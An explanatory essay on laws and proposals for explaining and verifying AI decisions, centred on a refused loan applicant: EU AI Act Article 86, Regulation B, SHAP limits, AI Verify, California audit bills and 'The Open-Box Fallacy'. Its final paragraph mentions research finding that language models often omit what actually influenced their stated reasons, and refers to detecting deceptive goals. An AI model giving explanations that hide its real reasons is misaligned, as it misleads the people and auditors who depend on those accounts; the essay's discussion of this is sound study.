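*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), in the EU's AI Act, gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain kinds of high-risk AI system. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so Article 86 could help a loan applicant even if a loan officer approved the refusal.

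The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act already applies on paper, but it is less clear when people can use it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act as a whole became applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the Act in July and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, but did not change Article 86.

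In practice, Article 86 probably will not apply to credit scoring before 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules that classify such systems as high-risk take effect. For high-risk systems already in use before that date, the amended Act covers the organisations that operate them only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date on. On the plain wording, a bank could therefore keep an unchanged model outside Article 86 even after December 2027, unless the model is meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. The GDPR duties already apply to automatic refusals, regardless of when the model came into use.

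### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The lender has to name the main factors that counted against the applicant. Under Regulation B, telling her only that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the rule, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty applies equally to lenders that use complex algorithms. In 2023 it added that there was "no special exemption for artificial intelligence" and that lenders could not just tick boxes on its sample form if the result failed to inform applicants accurately. A model might reject an applicant because of data that no sample form mentions.

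The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but left the act and the regulation in place, so lenders that use AI must still give specific reasons.

A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes. One removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending rule could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, so an audit's comparisons between groups now carry less legal weight in credit cases. None of the changes concerns refusal notices, and an individual applicant's right to reasons is unchanged.

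### Whether SHAP values would satisfy these laws

Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant only its SHAP values, 0.30 for income and 0.20 for late payments. None of these laws mentions SHAP, so the answers in the table are interpretations of their wording.

| Duty | Would the list be enough? | What the bank would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Probably not | A plain account of how her data led to the refusal, including the cut-off, and preferably what would have changed the result |
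| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The part the score played in the decision, and whether anyone could overrule it |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Not as bare numbers | A statement in words of the main reasons, such as the number of late payments |

The list would be most useful in the United States, where the lender has to identify the main factors. Even there, the lender has to choose the right calculation because, as shown earlier, one version of SHAP can attribute a decision partly to the applicant's neighbourhood when the model never uses it. A lender that copied this into a refusal notice would be giving a false reason. In the EU, the same list would mislead an applicant about the procedure "actually applied".

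The ranking of reasons for a refusal can also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. SHAP usually compares an applicant with the average applicant. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts that comparison, but it also accepts one with people who scored just high enough to get credit. If a refused applicant had a low income and late payments, and nearly everyone who narrowly qualified also had a low income, income would explain little of the difference in their scores, and late payments would rank first.

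### Programmes that offer verification

Singapore's AI Verify is a toolkit that companies run on their own models, so it is a self-assessment rather than an outside audit. Its technical tests compare error rates between groups (fairness), alter inputs to see whether outputs change (robustness), and use methods such as SHAP to show which inputs matter most (explainability). The company also answers questions about its procedures under eleven principles, such as accountability and human oversight, and cites supporting documents. The technical tests suit models that classify cases or predict numbers. Singapore offers a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for language models.

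AI Verify combines testing, in the engineering sense, with a review of documents. It doesn't certify that a system is safe or free of bias, and Singapore's authorities don't claim that it does. For the bank, an AI Verify report would be evidence about the model's average behavior. It could show that the model treats two groups alike, but not that four late payments in one file belong to someone else. An outside auditor who reran the technical tests on data she chose herself would have independent evidence.

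Two California laws signed in September 2026 cover outside checks on AI. SB 813 covers private organisations that verify AI systems. An early version from 2025 would have let the state's attorney general approve these organisations and given developers they certified some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. AB 1405, which covers auditors, would in its 2025 text have made them enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and let the public report misconduct. Legislators later amended both bills, so the signed laws may not include these provisions.

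The proposed public register of auditors would help people find out who checked a system and complain if the work was poor, but it wouldn't show that the auditor's methods detect errors. The proposed legal protection for certified developers would give them a reason to seek outside verification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient verifier. The value of certificates would therefore depend on how strictly the state supervises the organisations that issue them.

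### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) was an influential early defence of the idea that outsiders should be able to check developers' statements. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that ethical principles were not enough, because people outside a company couldn't tell whether it followed them. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technical norms and institutions rather than the manufacturer's advertising.

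*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a *verifiable claim* as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can assess with evidence and arguments. An auditor could disprove "the model does not receive the applicant's neighbourhood", but would find it hard to refute "We take fairness seriously". The paper distinguishes this looser sense of verification from formal verification. It also accepts that some important claims can't be verified, and that checking claims is not enough unless governments and standards bodies give developers reasons to behave well.

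Their ten recommendations fell into three groups:

- **Institutions:** a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits, exercises in which people look for ways to misuse a system, rewards for reporting bias and safety flaws, and sharing of information about AI incidents.
- **Software:** standards for audit trails in safety-critical systems, research on interpretability that supports audits, and tools that protect privacy.
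- **Hardware:** security features in AI chips, a detailed measurement of the computing power used in one project, and public money for academics' computing, so that they can test companies' claims.

Some of this has since happened, although it is hard to say how much the paper contributed. Brundage has continued the first recommendation by working on audits of the most capable models and setting up an institute to promote them. Tracing tools now record much of what an audit trail would need, if companies choose to store the text. In the United States, makers of automated vehicles must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, according to *The Open-Box Fallacy*.

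The largest change is in the legal powers of the European Union's AI Office. Under the July 2026 amendments, it can order certain companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, appoint independent auditors, inspect premises, and fine companies that supply misleading information. These powers apply mainly to systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and to those in very large online platforms and search engines, so they wouldn't normally cover a bank's own scoring model.

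Auditors also need suitable tools. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and catalogued 390 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). Many of the tools helped with setting standards or evaluating a system, but they found less support for other parts of the work, such as discovering harms and using the findings to get something changed. In the loan audit, good software exists for rerunning the model and calculating SHAP values. But the error was found because the auditor could get records from other lenders, which depends more on legal access than on software.

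### The case against requiring an open box

*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues against barring AI from important decisions until someone can explain how it works inside. It accepts that studying a model's internals produces valuable evidence, but argues that this evidence should not settle whether an organisation may use the model. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains reach each judgement, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

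The paper also argues that permission should cover a particular use of a model rather than the model in general, because a model's ability varies so much between similar tasks. In one field experiment, consultants with AI did better on many tasks than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to get one complex task right. The paper further argues that understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it. In a clinical study it cites, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in the model's internal representations and how well the model's output reflected them.

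The paper proposes six conditions for using AI in areas such as credit and medicine:

- Permission covers a defined use.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- The organisation monitors failures after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected can obtain reasons and appeal.
- There are rules, fixed in advance, for withdrawing the system.

Each condition scores 1 if the organisation meets and documents it, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

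VC = min(v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6)

A bank with an excellent record on five conditions but no monitoring plan would therefore score 0 and could not use its model. This is stricter than an average, which would give the bank 5/6, and it prevents a company from making up for a missing appeal process with better test results.

The paper also rates existing rules in five fields as high, medium or low on each condition. Rules on credit rate high for defined use, responsibility and appeal, medium for checking and withdrawal, and low for monitoring. Rules on medicine also rate low for monitoring. A review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US regulator found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of performance after release.

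All five fields have at least one low rating. If "low" counted as 0 and companies did only what the rules require, the minimum rule would block AI in all five. The paper presents the ratings as a diagnosis, not a measurement, and companies can do more than the law requires. Still, the proposal doesn't clearly distinguish a weak monitoring plan from an absent one, and under a minimum rule that distinction can determine whether AI is blocked.

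The most serious reply is that monitoring and liability can make a system better on average, but the applicant with someone else's late payments on her file still wants to know why the bank refused her. She is owed an answer because, as the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned, a right to contest a decision does not fully protect people who can't first understand the reasons for it. Without those reasons, she could only ask the bank to look at the same file again.

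The paper largely agrees, since one of its six conditions covers reasons and appeal. The Court did not require a system's inner workings to be open to inspection, and held that the algorithm alone would be a poor explanation. There is still no agreement on how to tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The paper would measure the appeal condition by whether there is a documented route, how long responses take and how appeals turn out. A bank could do well on all three measures while sending every applicant a plausible but false reason.

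An auditor can test a loan model's stated reason from outside. If the bank blames late payments, she can remove them and run the model again. Such a test is harder to design for a language model that writes a paragraph of reasons, because the researchers who planted hints found that models often leave out what influenced them. Evidence about the model's internals may then be the only way to tell whether a person has received the real reason. The paper accepts that such evidence may be necessary for detecting deceptive goals. It seems that it should also accept this wherever a person's appeal depends on the truth of an explanation that nobody can test from outside.
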